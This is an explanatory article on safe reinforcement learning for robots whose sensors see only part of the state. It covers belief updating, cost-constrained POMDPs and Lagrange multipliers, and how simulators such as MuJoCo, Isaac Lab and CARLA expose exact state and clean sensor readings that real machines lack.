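# Safe reinforcement learning when sensors show only part of the state: simulator training and deployed sensing

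## States, observations and safety limits

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a controller to do a task well while keeping the harm it causes, such as collisions, below a set limit. Engineers do much of this training in simulators, because a robot learning by trial and error makes many mistakes, and mistakes in a simulator don't injure anyone. A simulator also has an exact record of where everything is, which no real machine has.

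Suppose a warehouse robot is driving toward a blind corner, where shelving hides a person. The simulator stores the person's position as two coordinates, which the training program can pass directly to the controller. The real robot has only a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and the shelving blocks the pulses. A controller that learned to brake based on the coordinates would lack the input it needs to brake for the person on the real robot.

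In reinforcement learning, a controller (called an agent in the literature) repeatedly picks an action, the world changes, and the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The training algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward over time. The *state* is everything about the machine and its surroundings that determines what can happen next, including the person's position and the grip of the floor. An *observation* is what the sensors report at one moment, and it may be incomplete or wrong. The *history* is the sequence of past observations and actions available to the controller. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible current states, given that history. For example, it might include a 5% chance that someone is behind the corner. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations or histories into actions.

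### From full state to belief

The simplest model of this loop, a Markov decision process (MDP), has no sensors. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. A good policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, stress that an agent in an MDP always knows its current state, even though it may be quite unsure what its actions will do.

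A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the same components as an MDP, but the agent cannot observe the state directly. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(o \mid s',a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of how simulated and real robots differ, that a POMDP reduces to an MDP if the sensors deliver the full state without noise. Their example is a simulator with privileged information, which is available during training but not to the deployed policy. The warehouse robot can therefore train in an MDP and be deployed in a POMDP, although the building is the same.

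When sensors show only part of the state, a policy needs memory. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". The robot could store its whole history, but the history grows without end. A correct belief summarizes that history without losing any information about the current state.

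The agent computes a new belief from the old one in two steps. It first predicts, passing each possible state through the transition function to see where the last action could have led. Then it corrects, multiplying the probability of each resulting state by how likely the new observation would be there, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

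Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate belief updating with a corridor of four cells. The goal is in the third cell, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the robot in place. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each non-goal cell, moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells in order. Not seeing the goal rules out the third cell, and rescaling gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the robot is probably in the fourth cell.

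Actions in a POMDP can change both the world and what the agent knows, and the model does not distinguish between these effects. For example, a robot that swings wide before a corner takes a second longer but can see more of what is around it. The agent's belief about the state matches the true probabilities only if the agent computes it from correct transition and observation functions, a condition that matters a great deal for safety.

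### Adding a limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to the MDP a cost function $c(s,a)$, which counts harm, and a cost limit $d$. The policy must maximize expected reward while keeping expected total cost at or below $d$. One could instead subtract a penalty for collisions from the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for not doing this, which is that someone must guess in advance how many seconds of saved time are worth one collision, and that trade-off is hard to get right.

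The constrained POMDP, or CPOMDP, has both the hidden state and the limit, and it is the model that fits the warehouse robot. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, write its objective in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

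The cost depends on the true state $s_t$, while the action depends only on the history $h_t$. A collision with a person behind a corner causes harm whether or not the lidar detected the person. In one test world, an agent crosses a 7-by-7 grid toward a goal and pays a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. The agent does not observe its position. Instead, it receives one of five labels, such as "safe" or "near-hazard", and many cells share a label.

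An agent that acts on beliefs must replace the true cost with its average under the belief, $\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues note that when rewards are averaged this way, the agent can seem to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state. They answer that the average is the true expected reward if the belief comes from correct models. If the model is incorrect, however, a controller's calculated cost can stay within the limit while its actual cost exceeds it, for example because the belief assigns too high a probability to a corridor being empty.

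Papers also differ in how they add up cost, so the same limit $d$ can allow different amounts of total cost. Zaccaria and colleagues discount cost, whereas Hogewind and colleagues discount reward but count every cost in full. With a cost discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

These models predate deep learning by decades. Åström set out the problem of controlling a process without observing its full state in a 1964 IBM Nordic Laboratory report, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information*, and in a 1965 journal paper with nearly the same title. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) uses the example of a machine whose outputs give only probabilistic information about its internal condition. Kaelbling and colleagues brought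 this work from operations research into artificial intelligence in 1998. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, covered cost limits comprehensively for controllers that observe the full state.

Constrained POMDPs (CPOMDPs) combine partial observability with constraints such as safety limits. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, credit Zhao and Swami with a 2007 CPOMDP for radio devices that borrow spectrum without interfering with its primary users. They added an exact solution method that evaluates every candidate plan on both the objective and the constraint. They tested it on a monitor that must report a change in a signal quickly, with at most a 20% chance of a false alarm. The computed policy raises the alarm once the estimated probability of a change passes 0.40, whereas a known conservative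 rule waits for 0.80. Isom and colleagues warned that the method would not scale to large problems (planning in POMDPs is intractable in general), and the field was slow to follow up. In 2022, Hogewind and colleagues wrote that most approaches to safe reinforcement learning were still limited to fully observable settings.

### What a limit on expected cost permits

A limit $d$ on expected cost constrains the average over many runs, so it doesn't guarantee that harm never happens. If $d$ is 0.01 collisions per run, a policy that collides once in every hundred runs meets the limit. So does a policy that has no collisions in 9,999 runs and a hundred collisions in the next.

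Stricter formulations exist. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the total cost of a run must stay below a threshold with probability 1, so that no run can make up for another. With a threshold of zero this does rule harm out, at least inside the model. A middle course is to bound the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to get such a bound out of an ordinary expected-cost limit. For a run with steps 0 to $T$, charge $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ for each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ for each safe one, and require the expected total to be at most zero. The charges and credits add up to the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. The requirement thus holds the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, and the probability of having at least one cannot be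 larger than that. (Discounting loosens the bound slightly.)

If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most $\delta$, then the probability of harm is also at most $\delta$, but the converse does not hold. A policy that enters an unsafe region once in a thousand runs and then stays there for fifty steps has a probability of harm of 0.001 and an expected number of unsafe steps of 0.05. With $\delta = 0.01$, it fails the test on expected unsafe steps even though its probability of harm is a tenth of the limit.

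Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many CMDP algorithms satisfy the limit $d$ only once training has converged and may break it before then. Their own method requires every policy during training to respect $d$. Breaking the limit does no damage in a simulator, but it is a serious problem when learning continues on the real machine.

### The multiplier as a price

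The most common way to train under a cost limit is to put a price on cost and let the training algorithm find it. The price is a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier. Writing $J_r$ for expected total reward and $J_c$ for expected total cost, the algorithm works with the combined quantity

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

and alternates between two updates. It improves the policy as if the reward at each step were $r - \lambda c$. Then it moves the price by a small step $\eta$ in proportion to the excess cost, $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$. While the policy breaks the limit, the price goes up and collisions become less worthwhile; when the policy is under the limit, the price comes down. In the deep-learning version that Hogewind and colleagues use, a critic, which is a network that serves only in training,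 predicts future cost, and $\lambda$ multiplies its prediction.

Invented numbers for the blind corner illustrate this. Suppose each run passes one corner, the belief that someone is behind it is 5%, and a robot at full speed hits a person who is there two times in five. Full speed then causes 0.02 collisions per run on average. Creeping causes none but earns one unit less reward. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per collision, the advantage of full speed is $1 - 0.02\lambda$, which is positive until $\lambda$ reaches 50. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per run, the policy goes at full speed while the penalty is below 50, which breaks the limit and raises the penalty. Above 50 it creeps, which keeps collisions under the limit and lowers the penalty again. The best policy under this limit goes at full speed on a random half of its runs. Few safety engineers would approve a robot that chooses its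 speed at random at a blind corner, even though this policy meets the limit exactly. The example illustrates a general point that Hogewind and colleagues mention, that deterministic policies can be suboptimal in a CPOMDP.

If the same robot has access to the simulator's state, it speeds on the 95% of runs when nobody is there, creeps on the rest and never hits anyone. Compared with always creeping, it earns 0.95 units of extra reward per run at zero cost. The robot with only a lidar earns 0.5 extra units and uses up the whole cost limit. The physics, reward and limit are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the information each robot has.

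The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the penalty for breaking the safety limit, can oscillate during training in practice as well as in toy examples. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and adds a controller from control engineering to damp the oscillation, so far only in simulated environments. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent may break the limit during learning if $\lambda$ starts too small and learn too slowly if it starts too large. More fundamentally, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier penalizes violations summed over all states and so cannot enforce safety in each of them. In the standard set-up, the multiplier is also no longer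 updated once training ends, so it does not rise if the deployed robot collides more often than it did in simulation.

### Missing, noisy and mismatched observations

Missing information, noisy information and a mismatch between simulated and real sensors need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. They can be distinguished by how each affects the belief update, starting in each case from the 5% belief that someone is behind the corner.

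Information is missing when the shelving blocks every lidar pulse. An empty scan is then equally likely with or without a person behind it, so the update leaves the belief that someone is there at 5%. A thousand more scans from the same spot would not change that. Only moving the robot or adding a sensor elsewhere would help.

Suppose next that the robot has edged forward and has a line of sight, but its noisy lidar detects a person 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 2% of the time. An empty scan now lowers the belief from 5% to about 0.5%. A second one lowers it to about 0.05% if its errors are independent of the first. A controller with memory can average away this noise, provided it knows how noisy the sensor is.

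A controller can become overconfident that nobody is present when its deployed sensor is less reliable than the simulated one. Suppose the simulated lidar detects a person 90% of the time, but the real lidar detects a particular person in dark clothing only half the time. If the probability that this person is present starts at 5%, the controller lowers it to 0.5% after one empty scan, when the correct value is 2.6%. After a second empty scan, the controller computes 0.05%, when the correct value is about 1.3%. Its error grows from a factor of about five to a factor of about 25, so in this case more data makes the overconfidence worse.

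Aljalbout and colleagues give the mismatch a formal definition, alongside the corresponding one for physics. The *sensing gap*, which they call the perception gap, is the average difference between simulated and real observations of the same state. The *dynamics gap* is the average difference between how the simulated and the real world change after the same action:

$$G_{\text{sensing}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{real}}\Big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

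$$G_{\text{dynamics}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A lidar that misses dark clothing more often than the simulated one adds to the sensing gap, and a floor more slippery than the simulated one adds to the dynamics gap.

A blind corner can have a sensing gap of zero under this definition. If the simulated shelving blocks the simulated lidar exactly as the real shelving blocks the real one, the observations match, and a person around the corner is invisible in both. Even perfect sensor simulation therefore does not turn a POMDP into an MDP, because part of the state is still hidden.

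The average can also be misleading. In the dark-clothing example, the detection rates differ by 0.4, but only in the 5% of cases where a person is present. If $D$ is the difference in probability and the false-alarm rates are equal, the average gap at the corner is only 0.02, but all of it comes from cases where somebody can get hurt.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish both gaps from the performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. They argue that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, since a robust policy can perform well despite the differences. For safety, the relevant comparison is between expected costs, and a difference is harmful only when the real cost is higher than the simulated one. For example, a policy with a simulated cost of 0.009 exceeds a limit of 0.01 if its real cost is more than about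 11% higher.

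## Why simulators expose state that real sensors cannot measure

A simulator has exact values for the state because it needs them to calculate the next time step, whereas a real robot moves even if no sensor measures its velocity. Simulator manuals are the best evidence on this difference because they document what each program calculates and what a controller can read. They are weaker evidence on how much a simulated sensor differs from a particular real one, which must be measured on hardware.

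### One simulator step

MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide, and many robot-learning experiments run on it. Its stored state consists mainly of the positions and velocities of all the joints. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a chapter of the manual, one step goes as follows:

1. From the positions, the engine calculates where each body is and which bodies touch.
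2. From the velocities, it calculates damping and other forces that depend on motion.
3. It takes the controller's command and calculates the forces from the motors.
4. It solves for the accelerations, along with the contact forces that keep bodies from sinking into each other.
5. It uses the accelerations to move velocities and positions forward by a short time $h$.

With the simplest integration method, and ignoring the special treatment of rotations, the last operation is

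$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

where $q$ stands for positions, $v$ for velocities and $a$ for accelerations. The engine needs $v_t$ to get $v_{t+h}$, so the exact velocity is always in memory. Contacts are slightly different. The engine doesn't carry them over from one step to the next but recalculates them from the positions each time, because without them the robot would fall through the floor. The results stay in the same block of memory as the positions, and reading them costs no more than copying a few numbers.

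The simulator's manual treats reading internal state as normal use. It describes feedback controllers that depend on contacts and other intermediate results, and the engine calls the controller only after calculating them. A simulated controller can therefore act on the exact current state without delay.

MuJoCo's internal calculations don't use sensor readings, according to its *XML Reference*, so a programmer can skip them without changing the motion. Images and lidar scans also take extra work, because the simulator must render the scene or trace rays through it. A four-legged robot with twelve joints has a MuJoCo state of 37 numbers, 19 for positions and 18 for velocities, while one depth image of 640 by 480 pixels requires 307,200 distances. Simulators now run thousands of robots in parallel, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, and one such image for each of 4,000 robots would require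 about 1.2 billion distances. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-learning framework, calculates sensor data only when other code requests it, to avoid unnecessary computation, according to *isaaclab.sensors*.

The easiest way to train a policy in simulation is to give it the state. Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning tasks, does this for its simulated walkers and swimmers, whose observations consist mainly of positions and velocities from the MuJoCo physics simulator.

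The word "sensor" can hide whether a simulator returns a realistic measurement or the exact state. In Isaac Lab, a "measurement" may be a ray cast, a camera rendering or ground truth read directly from the simulation. Isaac Lab's *Pose Velocity Acceleration (PVA) Sensor* describes a sensor of the last kind, which returns the exact pose and velocity of any chosen part of the robot. mjlab, a learning library built on MuJoCo, lists accelerometers and gyroscopes alongside exact body positions among its 57 built-in sensor types. Even a reading named after a real instrument may be computed from exact positions, as with the "lidar" in the benchmark suite Safety-Gymnasium. A paper can therefore truthfully report that a policy uses only sensor readings even when no real robot could carry those sensors. Genesis World, another simulator, makes the difference explicit by giving each sensor one function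 that returns an imperfect reading and another that returns the noiseless value.

### Why a machine lacks the same values

Some quantities have no sensor. Friction arises when one surface presses on another, so a robot cannot measure the friction of a patch of floor before touching it. A camera may show that the floor looks wet, but this is only indirect evidence of friction. A simulator stores friction as a number that someone entered before the run.

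A robot moving at speed $v$ on a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs a distance of at least $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². At 2 m/s, that is 0.34 m on a dry floor with $\mu = 0.6$ and 1.02 m on a wet floor with $\mu = 0.2$. If the robot starts braking half a meter from a person, it stops in time on the dry floor but hits the person on the wet one.

Some real sensors need a clear line of sight to what they measure. Shelving can hide a person, tall grass can hide a ditch, and a robot's own hand covers the object it is grasping. A simulator needs no line of sight because it reads positions from memory. MuJoCo's camera-projection sensor computes where a chosen point would appear in an image, and it returns pixel coordinates even for a point behind the camera. The *XML Reference* leaves it to the user to filter out such points.

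Body velocity needs an estimate. Wheel encoders count turns, but the count gives the wrong speed when a wheel slips, and a legged robot has no wheels. Most robots carry an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines an accelerometer with a gyroscope. To get velocity from an accelerometer, the robot must add up acceleration over time, and any constant error adds up with it. Suppose the accelerometer has an uncorrected bias $b$ of 0.05 m/s², about half a percent of gravity. After 10 seconds the errors in velocity and position are

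$$\Delta v = b\,t = 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5\ \text{m/s}, \qquad \Delta x = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05 \times 10^2 = 2.5\ \text{m}$$

A robot can estimate its velocity and position by integrating accelerometer readings, but a constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² produces errors of 3 m/s and 90 m after a minute. An error of this size can occur even when the accelerometer is accurate. Its readings include the effect of gravity, which the robot must subtract using an estimate of its own tilt, and a tilt error of 0.3 degrees leaves about 0.05 m/s² of gravity in the result. Engineers therefore correct the velocity and position estimates with a second source, such as a camera, satellite positioning or the knowledge that a foot on the ground is not moving. The correction fails when that source fails, for example when the foot slips.

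A robot measures acceleration with an accelerometer and calculates velocity from it. Isaac Sim, the simulator under Isaac Lab, once required the reverse. When a user asked for accelerometer data in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is there simulated IMU data in isaac-sim?*, a developer answered that there was no IMU model yet, but that one could calculate acceleration from the exact velocity.

Readings also arrive late. A camera has to expose and transmit an image before software can find a person in it. If this takes 0.1 seconds, and the robot moves at 2 m/s toward someone walking toward it at 1.5 m/s, the person is 0.35 m closer than the latest reading indicates. The simulator MuJoCo gained built-in support for arbitrary sensor and actuator delays only in version 3.5.0, in February 2026. Messages between parts of a real robot can also get lost. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that real systems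 often slow the robot to a stop when the loss is prolonged, and that simulations almost never model this.

Contact force sensors exist, but many robots don't carry them. In simulation, MuJoCo's force sensor returns the force between any body and the body it is attached to. A real legged robot would need a load cell in every foot, which adds weight at the end of the leg, costs money and takes an impact at each step. Designers often estimate the force from motor current instead, but friction in the gears distorts the estimate.

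Motion capture is a middle case between simulators and ordinary sensors. Cameras around a room track reflective markers on the robot and nearby objects, and software combines the views into positions that are typically accurate to about a millimeter. Successive positions give a good estimate of velocity. The method works only inside the prepared room, and only for things whose markers are visible to enough cameras. A warehouse operator could install the cameras but could not put markers on every visitor. Motion capture also doesn't measure friction or contact force.

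Laboratory trials that rely on motion capture are good evidence that a policy can handle real dynamics, but weak evidence that it can work from the machine's own sensors. Motion capture is still useful for checking simulators. In a test that Aljalbout and colleagues call offline replay, engineers feed the actions of a real run into the simulator and measure how far the simulated states drift from the real ones. This requires a record of the real states, at least positions and velocities.

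### Six quantities that safety depends on

| Quantity | How the simulator has it | What the machine has | Harm an error can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body velocity | Stored state, exact at every step | An estimate from the IMU and encoders, sometimes with cameras or satellite positioning | Late braking; a fall after a misplaced step |
| Friction | A parameter for each surface | No measurement before contact; an inference from slip afterward | A skid into a person; a dropped load |
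| Contact force | A result of the contact calculation | Load cells or touch sensors if the robot has them; otherwise an inference from motor current | A crushed hand; a broken object |
| Terrain shape | A complete mesh or height map | Distances to visible surfaces only | A step into a hole; a fall down stairs |
| Other agents' positions | Stored state, whether or not anything hides the agent | Delayed detections of visible agents, with misses and false alarms | A collision with someone the robot did not detect |
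| Object pose (position and orientation) | Stored state | An estimate from images, often worst when the hand covers the object | A failed grasp; an arm that strikes something nearby |

All the values in the simulator column are exact only for the simulated world. Real materials deform under pressure, and their friction changes with speed. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators use simpler models, such as contact at single points, to compute faster. A policy that uses simulated contact forces therefore depends on values that few robots can measure and that come from a model that fits no real surface exactly. Simulated people create a similar problem because they usually follow predefined motion patterns, and a policy with access to their exact positions may exploit a pattern that no real pedestrian follows.

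### What simulated sensors leave out

Training on simulated sensor readings instead of the state removes the most obvious mismatch, but simulated readings are cleaner than real ones. Simple renderers treat a camera as an ideal pinhole. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, this omits effects such as lens flare, color fringes and the skewed shapes that appear when a camera records a moving scene line by line. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine, adds more of these effects. According to its *Sensors reference*, the color camera has grain, lens flare, blur and automatic exposure by default, while color fringing is available but set to zero.

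A simulated depth camera reads distances from the scene's geometry. CARLA stores the distance at each pixel as a 24-bit number covering 1,000 m, so neighboring values differ by about 0.06 mm, and the camera has no noise setting. Real depth cameras have errors that vary with range and surface. They also lose whole patches of data where a near object borders a distant background, and that border is often the edge of an obstacle the robot must avoid.

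Lidar simulators trace a straight ray for each laser pulse and record where it hits. CARLA's manual documents several simplifications:

- The scene stands still during each simulation step. If the lidar turns once per step, ten times a second, every point comes from the same instant. A real lidar on a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m during one turn, which distorts the scan unless software corrects for the motion.
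- The angles are perfect and the noise in distance is zero unless the user sets it.
- The strength of a return depends on distance and the air but not on the material. Dark clothing therefore makes no difference, although it could make a real lidar miss a person.
- The program deletes 45% of points at random by default. It can delete more when the return is weak, but at the default range of 10 m no return is weak enough.

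IAMAISim's *Lidar sensor*, part of the Project AirSim simulator manual, describes an ideal sensor that does not simulate the strength of returns.

How a simulator treats an empty reading matters even more for safety. MuJoCo's rangefinder returns −1 when its ray hits nothing, so −1 always means that no visible surface lies along the ray. A real lidar that gets no return may be pointing at open space, or at a dark coat, a mirror or a puddle. A policy that learned in MuJoCo to treat no return as free space would drive into the coat, mirror or puddle. MuJoCo also misrepresents glass. Its rangefinder ignores only fully invisible objects, so it gives a clean distance to a tinted glass door, whereas much of a real laser pulse passes through.

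Simulated inertial units often omit drift, the slow change of an instrument's bias over time, although the one in Genesis World includes it. In CARLA, the user can set random noise for the accelerometer and gyroscope, and a constant bias for the gyroscope only, all zero by default. Without an accelerometer bias, the 2.5 m error calculated above cannot occur unless the user writes extra code. CARLA's satellite positioning has a constant bias and random noise, while real receivers also have errors from signals that bounce off buildings. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.imu.imu*, the simulated inertial unit returns its exact pose in the world, which a real one cannot measure.

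Some developers deliberately leave sensor noise to the user. MuJoCo's developers removed its built-in sensor noise in April 2024. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog*, they considered noise the user's responsibility and knew of nobody who used the feature. They also had technical reasons, such as having no way to make the random numbers repeatable. A MuJoCo model file can still specify a noise level for a sensor, but the sensor returns noiseless readings. Similarly, NVIDIA's *Physics-based sensors* classes Isaac Sim's contact and inertial sensors as ground truth and suggests adding noise afterward.

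### Why fixed Gaussian noise is a poor substitute

Users who do add noise often add an independent random number to each reading, drawn from a Gaussian distribution of fixed width. Aljalbout and colleagues object that real sensor noise is often not Gaussian, depends on the state and persists from one reading to the next. A policy trained with the simpler noise may overfit to it and fail when the noise is real.

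The accelerometer shows how much persistence matters. Suppose that instead of a constant bias of 0.05 m/s² it has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05 m/s², and that the robot reads it every $h = 0.01$ seconds. Positive and negative errors now largely cancel. After $t = 10$ seconds the standard deviations of the velocity and position errors are approximately

$$\sigma_v = \sigma\sqrt{h\,t} \approx 0.016\ \text{m/s}, \qquad \sigma_x = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{h\,t^3}{3}} \approx 0.09\ \text{m}$$

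A single reading is typically off by the same amount in both cases, but the constant bias leads to a position error of 2.5 m and the independent noise to one of about 9 cm. An engineer who compared only the spread of single readings would miss this difference.

A policy with memory that trains on independent sensor noise can learn to trust averaged readings too much. If a simulated distance sensor is off by about 10 cm at random on each reading, the average of 100 readings is off by about 1 cm, and the policy learns that it can pass close to obstacles after many readings. If the real sensor reads 10 cm too far because someone bumped its mount, the average is still 10 cm too far, and the policy would keep too small a margin however many readings it took.

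CARLA's random deletion of lidar points has the same weakness. Suppose ten laser points fall on a person. If each has an independent 45% chance of deletion, all ten disappear about once in 3,000 scans. A coat that absorbs the laser removes all ten together, scan after scan. A policy trained in the simulator almost never encounters a person who produces no points, even though nearly half the points are missing.

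Sensor error also depends on the state. The error of a stereo camera, which calculates depth from two views, grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an error of 1 cm at 1 m becomes 16 cm at 4 m. Simulated noise fixed at 5 cm is therefore too large nearby and too small at the longer distances where a fast robot has to make its decisions. Errors that depend on surface or lighting can also coincide with danger. A wet floor, for example, reflects laser pulses away from a lidar and lengthens the robot's stopping distance. A noise model that doesn't depend on the state leaves out such combinations.

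### Costs that the machine cannot observe

In simulation, the cost that a safety limit applies to is often computed from information that the deployed machine lacks. CARLA's collision detector registers an event whenever its vehicle hits anything, and it returns the other object and the impulse of the impact. CARLA creates placeholder objects for buildings and bushes so that it can identify them too. The detector has no settings, so a user cannot configure it to miss a collision. Real cars have accelerometers that detect a hard crash, but the readings from a slow brush against a bicycle can resemble those from a bump in the road.

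Exact costs help during training, when the policy doesn't need the cost as an input. But the designer has to keep costs and inputs separate, because the same reading can serve as both. When MuJoCo's developers added a contact sensor in August 2025, they recommended it both as an input to learning agents and for environment logic, the code that assigns costs and ends runs.

After deployment, a robot that cannot detect its own collisions may not know that it has broken its limit. Suppose it continues to learn, and its bumper detects a fraction $q$ of the collisions, with no false alarms. The multiplier method described earlier raises the price of collisions only while the measured cost exceeds the limit $d$. It therefore enforces a weaker limit on the true cost $J_c$:

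$$q\,J_c \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J_c \le \frac{d}{q}$$

If the limit is $d = 0.01$ collisions per run and the robot records a fraction $q = 0.6$ of its collisions, it can have 0.0167 collisions per run, 67% more than the limit, while appearing to comply in its own records. An operator who counts violations from the robot's log will undercount them in the same way. If the limit concerns distance, such as never coming within half a meter of a person, a simulator can measure that distance even when shelving hides the person, but the real robot cannot count a violation involving someone it never detected.

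Aljalbout and colleagues add that the mismatch is particularly harmful for controllers that plan with a model and need the reward while they run. If the reward includes a penalty for exact collisions, such a controller has to use an estimate of that penalty outside the simulator.

The end of a run can also depend on privileged information. Many simulated tasks stop as soon as a collision happens, but a real robot that touches someone without detecting it keeps pushing, and its policy never trained on that situation. A simulator can also start a run with objects at precise positions and preset velocities, which a real machine cannot do, so training covers a different range of situations from deployment.

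Simulated collision reports are also less exact than they appear. To save time, engines replace detailed shapes with boxes, spheres and other simple shapes, and check for overlap only at intervals. If the checks are 5 milliseconds apart, a drone flying at 15 m/s moves 7.5 cm between them. A small drone could pass through a thin cable in that gap without the simulator recording a collision, and a policy that learned to fly this way would crash into a real cable. An engine that represents a curved robot arm as a box can also report a collision when the arm itself would have cleared the obstacle.

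### What better models and added sensors can repair

Better sensor models reduce the sensing gap. *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, 2020) combined ray casting with a neural network that learned from real scans how real returns differ from ideal ones. The scenes came from a fleet of vehicles driven around several cities. This approach can reproduce effects nobody has written equations for, but only if they occur often enough in the recordings, and a person in dark clothing on a wet night may be too rare.

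Domain randomization, which trains the policy across many randomly varied simulators, requires less knowledge of the particular sensor. Engineers can draw a new bias, delay and failure pattern for every run, and a policy with memory may learn to estimate them during the run. The variation has to include the right kind of error, because varying the width of independent noise from run to run never produces a bias. Engineers can also choose sensors that are easier to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth images and point clouds usually transfer better than color images, and they also recommend sensors with well-understood noise.

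Even a perfect sensor model can only make a blind corner in simulation as uninformative as the real one, which gives the policy a reason to slow down there. The deployed sensors still can't detect a person behind the shelving, and teacher-student training, in which a policy with access to the state trains one without it, doesn't change what they can measure.

An extra sensor can supply missing information. A ceiling camera above the blind corner would show the hidden person, and a touch-sensitive cover would register contacts that a bumper misses. Each sensor also adds errors and delays. If the camera's network link fails and the robot keeps using the last image of an empty aisle, it is less safe than a robot with no camera that slows down at every corner. Two sensors that each miss 10% of people will both miss the same person only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to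 10% of the time if darkness or rain causes them to miss the same people.

Even expensive sensors can't directly measure the friction of the floor ahead of the robot. The robot can brake gently now and then to test the floor under it, but the next patch may be different. It can also drive more slowly, which Aljalbout and colleagues list among the practical ways to make a policy less sensitive to modeling errors, delays and sensor noise. At 1 m/s, the robot from the braking example stops within 0.26 m on the wet floor, which is less than it needs at 2 m/s on the dry floor.

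## Mathematical results on safety with incomplete information

Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse through either of two corridors or by a detour, and a hazard is equally likely to be in either corridor. The robot receives a reward of 10 for using a corridor, but incurs a safety cost of 1 if the hazard is there. The detour has a reward of 4 and no cost. The expected cost per run may not exceed 0.1.

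If the robot knows the state, it always takes the empty corridor and earns 10 at zero cost. Without a sensor, either corridor has an expected cost of 0.5, so the robot can use one on only 20% of its runs, and it earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. With a sensor that locates the hazard correctly 90% of the time, the corridor that looks empty has an expected cost of 0.1. That is exactly the limit, so the robot can take it on every run and earn 10. For a sensor with accuracy $q$ between 0.5 and 0.9, the best reward is

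$$4 + 6 \times \frac{0.1}{1-q}$$

where the fraction is the share of runs on which the robot can afford a corridor.

If the sensor's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% after deployment, the policy still takes a corridor on every run and earns 10, but its expected cost doubles to 0.2. An engineer who monitors only the reward would miss this, and the robot would still calculate a cost of 0.1 because it uses the old accuracy. Only a count of the hits would reveal the change, since they would rise from about 10 to about 20 per hundred runs. The best policy for the worse sensor takes a corridor on half the runs and earns 7. A designer could deploy that policy from the start, but it would earn 3 less while the sensor works well.

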